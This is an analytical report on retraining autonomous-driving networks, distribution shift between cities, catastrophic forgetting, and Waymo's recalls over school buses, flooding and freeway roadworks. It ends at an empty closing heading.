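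A planner's collision rate can vary widely even within a single city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained only on Boston data. Its planned paths led to collisions in 0.01% of cases in Boston, but in 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. A method that adjusted the network during the test recovered between 8% and 45.5% of the lost performance. *RoCA* (2025) added a module that more than halved the collision rate of another Boston-trained planner in Singapore, without using any data from Singapore.

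These tests score plans on recordings, but Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used closed-loop simulation. They trained a network by imitation on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and tested it on 800 from Singapore, where it reached its goal in 42% of scenes. A network trained on the same amount of Singapore data managed only 55%, so much of the failure came from a weak method and a small dataset, and the change of city made it worse. The main problem was leaving the road, which happened in 36.0% of scenes, compared with 3.9% for collisions. Networks trained on Singapore data kept to the left in Boston, and in one scene two of the cars met head-on.

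Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston network further with reinforcement learning. Training on Boston streets brought only limited improvement in Singapore. Training in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density raised its success rate there to between 87% and 94%, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. This is encouraging for companies that want to expand, but it suggests that driving more miles in the old city is a poor substitute for preparing for the new one. The simulator gave the network processed positions of nearby cars and lanes, so the experiment did not test whether it could interpret camera images of Singapore's streets.

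Some driving skills transfer without preparation. *CORAL* (2026) trained a policy in one simulated town and tested it in seven others. The policy succeeded in at least 68% of attempts in each new town, and in 94% in one of the better towns. But the routes were only 100 to 150 metres long and had no other traffic, and in the hardest town the car still hit something in 25% of attempts.

### Retraining from driver takeovers

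Two studies by overlapping groups at Tsinghua University come closest to what robotaxi companies do. Both start from disengagements by human drivers.

In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained the path planner of autonomous buses that run on fixed routes with a human ready to take over. The system saves an event when 20 frames of manual driving follow 30 frames of automatic driving. Many takeovers are casual, so the researchers replayed the events in simulation and kept 756 in which the original planner consistently failed.

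This selection misses mistakes that the driver did not notice or put up with, as well as those that the simulation fails to reproduce. If late braking and passing cyclists too closely are equally common, but drivers take over in 90% of cases of late braking and only 10% of close passes, the recordings will contain nine times as many cases of late braking as close passes. A network that learns from them will improve mainly at avoiding late braking, which drivers already catch most of the time.

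Because 756 events are few, the system makes altered copies of each. In safe copies it may shift the bus slightly or remove irrelevant road users, and in unsafe copies it may put a slow vehicle directly ahead. The network learns to represent the safe copies like the original event and the unsafe ones differently, while also imitating the human's correction. The researchers tested four versions of the planner in closed-loop simulation on more than 2,500 scenes, all from past disengagements:

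| Planner | Overall score | Scenes without a collision | Scenes without leaving the road | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.56 | 94.61% | 98.64% | 41.08 |
| Retrained on the events | 51.53 | 94.49% | 99.16% | 44.50 |
| Retrained on events and safe copies | 51.23 | 94.05% | 92.22% | 37.74 |
| Full DTCCL method | 69.66 | 96.48% | 99.02% | 75.42 |

The full method scored 56% higher than the original planner and 35% higher than direct retraining. The paper's headline gain of 48.6% matches neither comparison. Much of the improvement came from making more progress along the route and keeping a greater margin before a possible collision. The full method also reduced collisions from about 5.4% of scenes to 3.5%, while direct retraining did not reduce them.

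These figures are informative about the kinds of scene in which the buses had already had trouble. Yang and colleagues don't state whether the 756 training events are among the test scenes, so it is unclear how many test scenes were new to the planner. Their procedure includes a check on ordinary scenes before each release, but they report no results from it, and they did not test the planner on another route.

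*DRARL* focuses on deciding which disengagements were the policy's fault, using 2,843 of them from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. A separate network, trained on what the policy encountered in the past, predicts how each nearby road user could move. If a road user does something the network gave less than a 0.01% chance, the system treats that moment as the start of the cause, and if none does, it discards the event.

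The filter correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as casual takeovers. This rose to 99.7% when it ignored everyone more than 20 metres away. In another test, a simulated driver stopped for rubbish that the car's perception had missed, and the filter correctly found that the policy was not at fault in 94.7% of 600 frames. Neither test measured how often the filter discards a real policy failure. It is bound to discard some, because it looks only for strange behaviour by other road users. If everyone else drives normally and the car fails because of an odd lane layout, the filter discards the event. It could also discard failures at roadworks or on flooded streets.

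For the retraining test, the researchers rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking vehicle cutting in. They trained a policy on about 5% of each set and tested it on the full sets in a simulator. It passed 82% of the crossing cases and 81% of the cut-ins, compared with 55% and 58% for a policy trained on simple replays. Collisions fell from 45% to zero in the crossing cases and from 42% to 6% in the cut-ins. To pass, the car also had to avoid getting stuck, so with the retrained policy it must have got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-ins.

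When practice began at the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, because the error usually came earlier. *DRARL* shows that a policy can learn from a handful of events and handle new variations on them. The study also included variants in which the other road user behaved less aggressively, as a check against excessive caution. But the original training and the tests used the same map, and the paper reports no separate score for ordinary driving or for another city.

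### Catastrophic forgetting

A score for ordinary driving would help show whether retraining had damaged older skills. When engineers retrain a network only on new events, training minimises the average error on those events, but the error on earlier data can rise. A large rise is called catastrophic forgetting. The third bus planner in the table may show a mild form of it, since it stayed on the road in 98.6% of scenes before retraining and 92.2% after.

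The usual remedy is replay, the mixing of old and new data that Luo and colleagues used:

L(θ) = (1 − α) L_old(θ) + α L_new(θ)

The weight α controls how much the new events count. The bus planner began with about a million samples of urban driving. If engineers added the 756 events as one sample each and drew at random, only about one training example in 1,300 would be new, and the new events would barely affect the network. Engineers therefore have to give them extra weight, which increases the risk of forgetting. DAgger uses the fullest form of replay, training every new network on the whole collection.

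Engineers can also penalise the new network for departing from the old one. Yang and colleagues include this penalty in their training, and Wang and colleagues used a similar one to preserve the Boston network's humanlike driving during its training in Singapore. However, the penalty also preserves the old network's faults.

Replay protects only the skills that the old data represent well. A company that retrains a general driving network on pilot recordings therefore needs old data that include roads outside the pilot. For example, the old data might contain few winter drives and the pilot might add none. Each round of retraining could then make the network slightly worse on snow while improving its results on the pilot's streets, and only a test on snow would reveal the decline.

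### Why robot arms are an easier case

Fleet learning can work very well when the task stays the same. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 robots, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The robots also outperformed people doing the same tasks by remote control by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Training with 96 robots instead of 16 raised the success rate on phone packaging from 86.7% to 98.3%.

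With only eight robots, retraining made the policy worse than it had been at the start on phone packaging and stool assembly. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that so few robots did not collect successes varied enough to match the policy's various failures. The 16-robot system's success rate on phone packaging was 86.7% when it favoured examples of success relevant to its failures, but 64.2% when it chose them at random.

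In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) also improved robots using the robots' own experience. Their robot generates several possible movements and carries out the one closest to a path that an AI model has sketched on the camera image. Retraining on the successful attempts improved performance by 10% on average in simulation, and on real robots the gains matched those from human demonstrations.

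Public roads lack several of the conditions that made these results possible. In the 96-robot study, operators reset the scene, so each attempt began in much the same way. The robots used for testing were also the same model as those used in training and did the same tasks. As a result, the test situations were similar to the training situations. On a road, by contrast, other people react to what the car does.

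Success is also harder to define in traffic. A closed phone box with everything inside is a clear success, and it makes sense to imitate the movements that led to it. Nearly every taxi ride reaches its destination, including rides with a near miss on the way, so a fleet that imitated all its completed trips would also imitate the driving that led to near misses. The tolerable failure rate is also much lower in traffic. The best phone-packaging policy failed in two of 120 trials, which would be disastrous if each failure were a crash.

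The buses in the DTCCL study operate more like the robots than most road vehicles do, because they pass the same junctions every day. A robotaxi pilot within a fixed boundary has some of this repetition too, but a private car has much less, especially when its owner drives to another state.

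## Waymo's August 2025 release and the stopped school buses

The Tsinghua studies of buses and robotaxis changed one network and measured how it then drove. In a robotaxi, the part that engineers change usually passes its output to other parts of the software, so the change can cause problems in parts they didn't touch. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, documents such a case.

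An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

### A new prediction method and an old feature

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature that keeps the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as city buses and school buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

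As an example with invented numbers, suppose the feature moves the car whenever the predicted chance that the car is blocking a bus exceeds 0.5. For a school bus loading children, the old method predicts 0.2 and the car waits, while the new method predicts 0.6 and the car drives off. The feature's code is the same in both releases. It always put clearing the way ahead of waiting for the stop arm, but the two never conflicted under the old predictions.

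Let f be the prediction method, g the part of the software that turns predictions into actions, and s the situation. The release replaced g(f_old(s)) with g(f_new(s)). Engineers can test f_new by comparing its predictions with what road users went on to do, and they may have tested g thoroughly on the outputs of f_old. The software can pass both tests without anyone having seen what g does with f_new's output for a stopped school bus.

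Tests that measure only prediction accuracy could easily miss the problem, because they usually report an average. Suppose the old method makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 test predictions and the new one makes 4,000. The new method would look clearly better even if it got all 50 of the predictions about stopped school buses wrong and the old one got them all right.

Breaking the results down by type of vehicle would reveal those 50 errors. But the software can also fail when its prediction is correct. A bus driver waiting for the last child to board does intend to drive on soon. A method that detects this intention more reliably is a better predictor, but the car must still wait. In that case the error lies entirely in what the software does with the prediction.

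To catch the fault before release, engineers would have to run the complete software in closed-loop simulation, in a scene that triggers the fault, and check that the car stays stopped until the school bus's signals are off. Waymo writes that the fault appeared "in certain circumstances", which could include the presence of a second priority vehicle, such as a city bus waiting behind the robotaxi. If so, a test with only a school bus might never reveal the fault. Waymo does not describe its tests of the August release in the recall report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had no such scene or had one that failed to trigger the fault.

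Waymo's fix fits this explanation. The corrected software no longer puts making way for another vehicle ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo does not mention undoing the new prediction method. Changing the priority is more reliable than undoing that method, because the change should hold even if a later release alters the predictions again.

Waymo also does not say in the report that the new prediction method came from retraining on fleet data. It may have, since driving companies commonly train networks for prediction, but engineers could instead have changed the network's design or the code around it. The case is therefore not evidence that retraining on fleet data caused the fault.

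The August 2025 release is still relevant to retraining because the same problem can occur whenever an old rule receives new predictions, whatever produced them. An engineer who edits a rule by hand knows roughly which situations the edit affects, but a company that retrains a network every few weeks doesn't know this about each new version, and it keeps giving its older rules inputs they have never had before.

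### From the first event to the recall

Waymo installed the August release on most of its cars in mid-September. In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected this, but the company connected it to the fault only later. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of these incidents found the cause and wrote a fix.

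On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software, so no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

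The fleet's own data worked well for detecting the fault, which involved two parts of the software. Engineers traced it within about five weeks of the first known event. Limited use of the release before mid-September had produced no known events, although Austin's schools opened on 19 August. A small rollout's chance of revealing a rare fault depends on how many miles it covers.

Eighteen days passed between the decision to send out the hotfix and the last installation, and cars without it kept encountering school buses during that time. Installing an update gradually is a sensible precaution against new faults, but it leaves the known fault on the remaining cars for longer. Waymo could perhaps have returned to the release before the August one, which by its own account did not have the fault, but it does not discuss this option in the report.

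The August release probably does not explain every passing. An increased rate implies that some passings happened before it, and local records support this. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, three months before the release. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) recorded 19 between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 have no stated cause.

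The videos also show more than one kind of mistake. In some, a car stops briefly and then drives around the bus, as the recall report describes. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes others in which a car drives past the first stop arm, halts abruptly beside the bus and then passes the second arm. In those cases the car may have recognised the signals too late, and changing the ranking of priorities would not correct that.

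An event in Atlanta is similarly hard to classify. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. The car then steered around the front of the bus, past students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. Waymo told reporters that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. If Waymo's explanation is right, the main difficulty was visibility. The date matches the first known event in the recall report, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA says they are the same event.

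### The dispute over the hotfix

On 5 November, the day the first cars received the hotfix, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had made software updates to improve driving around school buses. The district replied on 20 November in its *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district counted 19 passings of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

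The district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

The five passings are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they appear. The last took place on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the faulty software. The passings do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

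Later passings are harder to explain away. Austin issued Waymo's 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, two weeks after the last installation (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). The school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*).

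In early December the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a test. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said another two or three violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations as of mid-January.

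Waymo's vehicles passed stopped school buses five times in the roughly eight weeks after the hotfix was installed, or about 0.6 times a week, compared with 1.5 times a week before. Holidays account for part of the drop, and the numbers are small, but the hotfix most likely removed one cause and left others.

Waymo considered the hotfix sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the events involved a collision, and that Waymo does better around school buses than human drivers.

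Human drivers set a low standard. Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August 2025, and Waymo's 19 passings equal about 0.3% of that number. But the comparison depends on how often each group encounters a stopped bus. Waymo's cars are worse than the average driver if they account for 0.1% of those encounters in Austin, and considerably better if they account for 1%. Peña's "thousands" is a national figure and too vague to settle the question.

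NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA could use that number to calculate a rate for Waymo. The letter also requested every measure Waymo uses to assess the software's safety, reliability and prediction performance. These measures might show how Waymo assessed the August release before it reached the road.

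Even if Waymo's cars do pass fewer stopped school buses than human drivers, the company had a known fault on thousands of cars and could control when they drove. The case for a pause was strongest between 30 October, when Waymo had found the fault and decided to repair it, and 17 November, when the last car received the hotfix. The district's demand went much further, and would have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would never break a traffic law, which no operator can honestly do. Pausing only on school bus routes might have been a workable compromise, though Waymo would have needed up-to-date routes from the district.

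### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, for a different immediate reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before eight on a clear morning, a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

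The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

In the January event, the software kept the car waiting and requested advice, and a person gave the wrong answer, whereas in the fault that Waymo recalled, the software decided to drive on. The hotfix could not have prevented the person's error, because it concerned how the software ranks two of its objectives. The January event was therefore not a failure of the hotfix, although the district was right to count it as another illegal passing.

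The agent's error also doesn't excuse the rest of the system. Waymo decided which questions its cars send, what the agents can see and how much an answer counts. The software was unsure enough about the bus's signals to need help, even in plain daylight. It then relied on a single "No", and the NTSB mentions no second check. A more cautious design might require two agents to agree before a car passes a school bus, though this would cause some unnecessary waiting.

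Before the event, NHTSA had asked Waymo in its December letter what criteria the software or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It had also asked how the company designs changes to the interface its agents use.

Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that, after meeting the district in December, Waymo spoke of collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This and the prompt on East Oltorf Street suggest that the software still had difficulty recognising active signals, which may help explain the remaining passings. If training had included too few kinds of bus and light, that would be a coverage gap and would need a different remedy from the August regression. The evidence for this is indirect, and Waymo has not published causes for the individual passings after November.

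### The federal investigations

The Atlanta event prompted NHTSA to begin a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar events had already happened. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop service during the hours the district had named, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall eleven days later.

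On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later passings. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents identified during the preliminary evaluation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The query, still open on 2 December 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA has closed. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, but it could press for a new or wider recall if it finds that the remedy failed.

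NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the software fix is difficult to interpret without the total, which the agency keeps confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the total includes all 19 of Austin's early passings, at least 20 must have come later. But almost a year passed between the hotfix and the recall query, compared with three months from the start of the school year to the hotfix. Even allowing for the summer holidays, most incidents would still fall in the later period if the weekly rate had halved.

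Waymo's answer to the query casts some doubt on this favourable reading. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the company said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If the passings also stopped in March, the later incidents all happened within about four months that included the winter holidays. Those months had roughly as much school time as the three months before the hotfix, but more incidents. The national rate would then have hardly fallen in the first months after the hotfix, unless the fleet grew quickly or people reported more of what they saw.

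Alternatively, Waymo's cars may have continued to pass stopped school buses after March without being cited. A citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the car. All 519 of Austin ISD's buses carry cameras, but buses in other districts may not. Waymo's statement is therefore encouraging about Austin but weaker evidence about other cities. NHTSA can resolve this if it obtains the date, place and software version of each incident. In December 2025 it requested these details for the incidents up to then.

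The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. As of September 2026, the board had not yet determined a probable cause. It is examining the 12 January event and the other times Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, so its findings may cover both the software and remote assistance. The NTSB cannot order Waymo to change either, but companies usually adopt its recommendations.

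## Waymo's 2026 recalls: flooded roads and freeway roadworks

In spring 2026 Waymo decided on two more recalls, for driving into floodwater and into freeway roadworks. The company had traced one cause of its school bus violations to a single release, but it named no release that had introduced either of these faults, and it did not attribute them to training on fleet data. They look more like coverage gaps than regressions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported more than 100 million driverless miles, but few of those miles can have included a flooded fast road or a closed freeway lane.

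### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and did not stop. The water swept it away, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The flooded-road recall covers 3,791 driving systems, the oldest produced in March 2022, as Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

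Since the software had noticed the water, the error lay at least partly in what it did next. Let p be the chance that the water is impassable, L the harm from driving into impassable water, and C the harm from stopping. The car should stop when

p × L > C

Stopping does more harm on a fast road, where the car behind may not brake in time. With L = 100, the car should stop if p is above 1% when C = 1, but only if p is above 10% when C = 10. Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice, but either too high a value for C at higher speeds or too low an estimate of p would produce the behaviour in the recall.

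Waymo's San Antonio service was about eight weeks old. Years of driving in less flood-prone cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles would have given engineers few examples of deep water on a fast road, so this was probably distribution shift after a move to a new area.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May. Waymo paused service that month in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Engadget calls the April measures a software update, but the report Waymo filed with NHTSA describes only operating restrictions.

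That report, dated 6 May, and the acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026) both list the final remedy as still in development. Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September with software better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route. It opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither local outlet identifies the new software as the recall's final remedy, so it is unclear whether Waymo has released one.

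Waymo's cars still had trouble with water during heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November. One blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. The cause of each stall is not public. If some cars stopped because the software had become more cautious, Waymo had partly exchanged one error for another. Lowering the value of p at which a car stops keeps some cars out of dangerous water, but it also makes them stop at more puddles unless the software gets better at judging depth.

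### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

The freeway recall began with six cars in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Each failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 2 July, records that the company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures.

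On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the roadworks, prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of them, or both.

The April measures could work well in Phoenix and still do nothing for a car in the Bay Area. If a closure is planned, the company can load it into the map and route the car to another ramp, so the software never has to read the sign. A car that is already on the freeway when a lane closes must recognise the cones itself, and it must also give them enough weight. To put this in symbols, let m be the chance that the map already shows the closure, r the chance that the software recognises it on the spot, and q the chance that another hazard then takes priority. If a closure on the map always keeps the car out, the chance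 of entry is

(1 − m) × (1 − r(1 − q))

Suppose r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so the second bracket is 0.19. Raising m from 0 to 0.95 cuts the chance of entry from 19% to about 1%. If a closure is missing from the map, m stays at 0 and the chance stays at 19%. Even perfect recognition (r = 1) would lower that chance only to 10%. Waymo does not state whether the Bay Area closures were on its maps, so this example shows only why the two patterns could need different remedies.

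Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. The new software recognises freeway roadworks better and gives them higher priority. It also slows a car that may already be inside roadworks, which limits the harm when recognition comes late. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered roadworks.

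The problem continued after the remedy. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a separate incident, a car briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. A list of planned closures or better recognition of cones would not have prepared it for a moving police roadblock.

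On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency said the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere and on 19 November filed another recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It is still working on the remedy and reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

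Eleven incidents in 40 days are not enough to tell whether the June software made much difference. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, and nobody outside the company can calculate an incident rate without the number of freeway miles driven. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so it had less experience of freeway roadworks than its long record on city streets suggested.

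### The San Francisco power outage

Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Cars with the same software tend to repeat a mistake in the same conditions, whereas human drivers differ, so if one misses a sign the next may see it. If each car had a 1% chance of missing a closure, independently of the others, the chance that seven given cars would all miss it would be one in 100 trillion. Because the cars behave alike, training a network on seven recordings of one closed lane may improve it little more than training it on one.

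On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco exposed a fault in Waymo's service that depended on scale. The failure put out traffic lights across much of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

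Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

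An example with invented numbers shows how a sound precaution can fail this way. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. A small outage adds three a minute, and no car has to wait. A large outage adds 13, so requests arrive at 15 a minute and the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another half hour for an answer. Neither a test with one car at one dark signal nor a small outage would reveal the problem.

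Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet's software to give cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and revised training for first responders. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but they also mean fewer human checks, and Waymo gives no figures on how often those checks had prevented a mistake.

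Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which adds that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent. Simulation often has the same limitation. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a vehicle that follows a script, but two automated cars on the same paths collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's method searches for scenes with many different interactions between cars, and it triggered a greater variety than existing methods did. But it is designed to use few cars in each scene, so it would not reproduce a citywide queue for remote assistance.

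### Restricting operation or changing the software

In 2026, Waymo responded to coverage gaps by restricting where and when its cars drove and by changing how they drove, usually in that order.

| | Restricting operation | Changing the software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same day after the San Antonio flood; one day after the Bay Area roadworks entries | First cars updated 29 days after the Bay Area entries, last cars after 42 |
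| Side effects | Lost or longer trips; fewer recordings of the excluded conditions | Possible regressions; possibly more unnecessary stops |
| Evidence needed | That the hazard exists, and where or when to expect it | That the car handles the hazard in its variations and still drives well elsewhere |

Restricting where the cars drive is the better first response because a company can do it while understanding very little about the fault. On 19 May Waymo did not yet know why seven cars had driven between the cones, but it could take the fleet off the freeways. Waymo also owns all the recalled cars, so it did not have to persuade customers to accept the restriction.

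How much service Waymo has to suspend depends on how well it can predict the hazard. Forecasters can often predict storms, and five days after the November stalls, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of heavy rain. The pause came in Thanksgiving week and had no announced end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A lane closure or police roadblock can appear at almost any hour, so the only dependable restriction is to keep the cars off freeways altogether. If Waymo predicts a hazard poorly and restricts service only narrowly, its cars will still encounter the hazard, as may have happened in Atlanta in May.

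Restrictions also do not fill the gap in the training data, although Waymo can fill some of it by continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. A restriction gives Waymo time to fix the software, but it is not evidence that the software has improved.

New software can restore the service and might also help in places where nobody expected the hazard. But it needs much stronger evidence, and the freeway case suggests that Waymo did not have enough. The company began to return to freeways nine days after the first cars received the June software. Its recall report, like the one for the school buses, contains no test results. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV will keep the ban until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions".

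Sometimes the software change can come first. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall. It would have been hard to restrict the cars to places where they wouldn't meet officers directing traffic, because this happens on ordinary streets without warning.

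### Waymo's overall safety record

None of this means Waymo's cars are dangerous on average. Rivers relays the company's claim that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Evidence from outside the company is also favorable. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had put many more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars cause no injuries.

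A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault, because the rate averages over all driving. Suppose, with invented rates, that human drivers have one serious crash per million miles. Over 200 million miles they would have 200, and a fleet with 95% fewer would have ten. If each of the 24 known entries into freeway roadworks or closed lanes added a one in ten chance of a serious crash, the fleet's expected total would rise to 12.4, which is still about 94% fewer than human drivers would have.

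Waymo's good record is still a reason not to restrict its cars more than necessary. If the company's claim is even roughly right, a passenger who takes a human-driven taxi during a pause is less safe on an ordinary street. But the average covers only the conditions in which the cars drive. Waymo launched in Denver in September but is still testing in snow, and if it parks its cars during a storm, the average doesn't measure how safely they would drive in one. Waymo also hasn't published the chance that a car approaching roadworks will drive through the cones, which is the number that matters to a road worker behind them.

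## What a pilot's miles can prove about the next release

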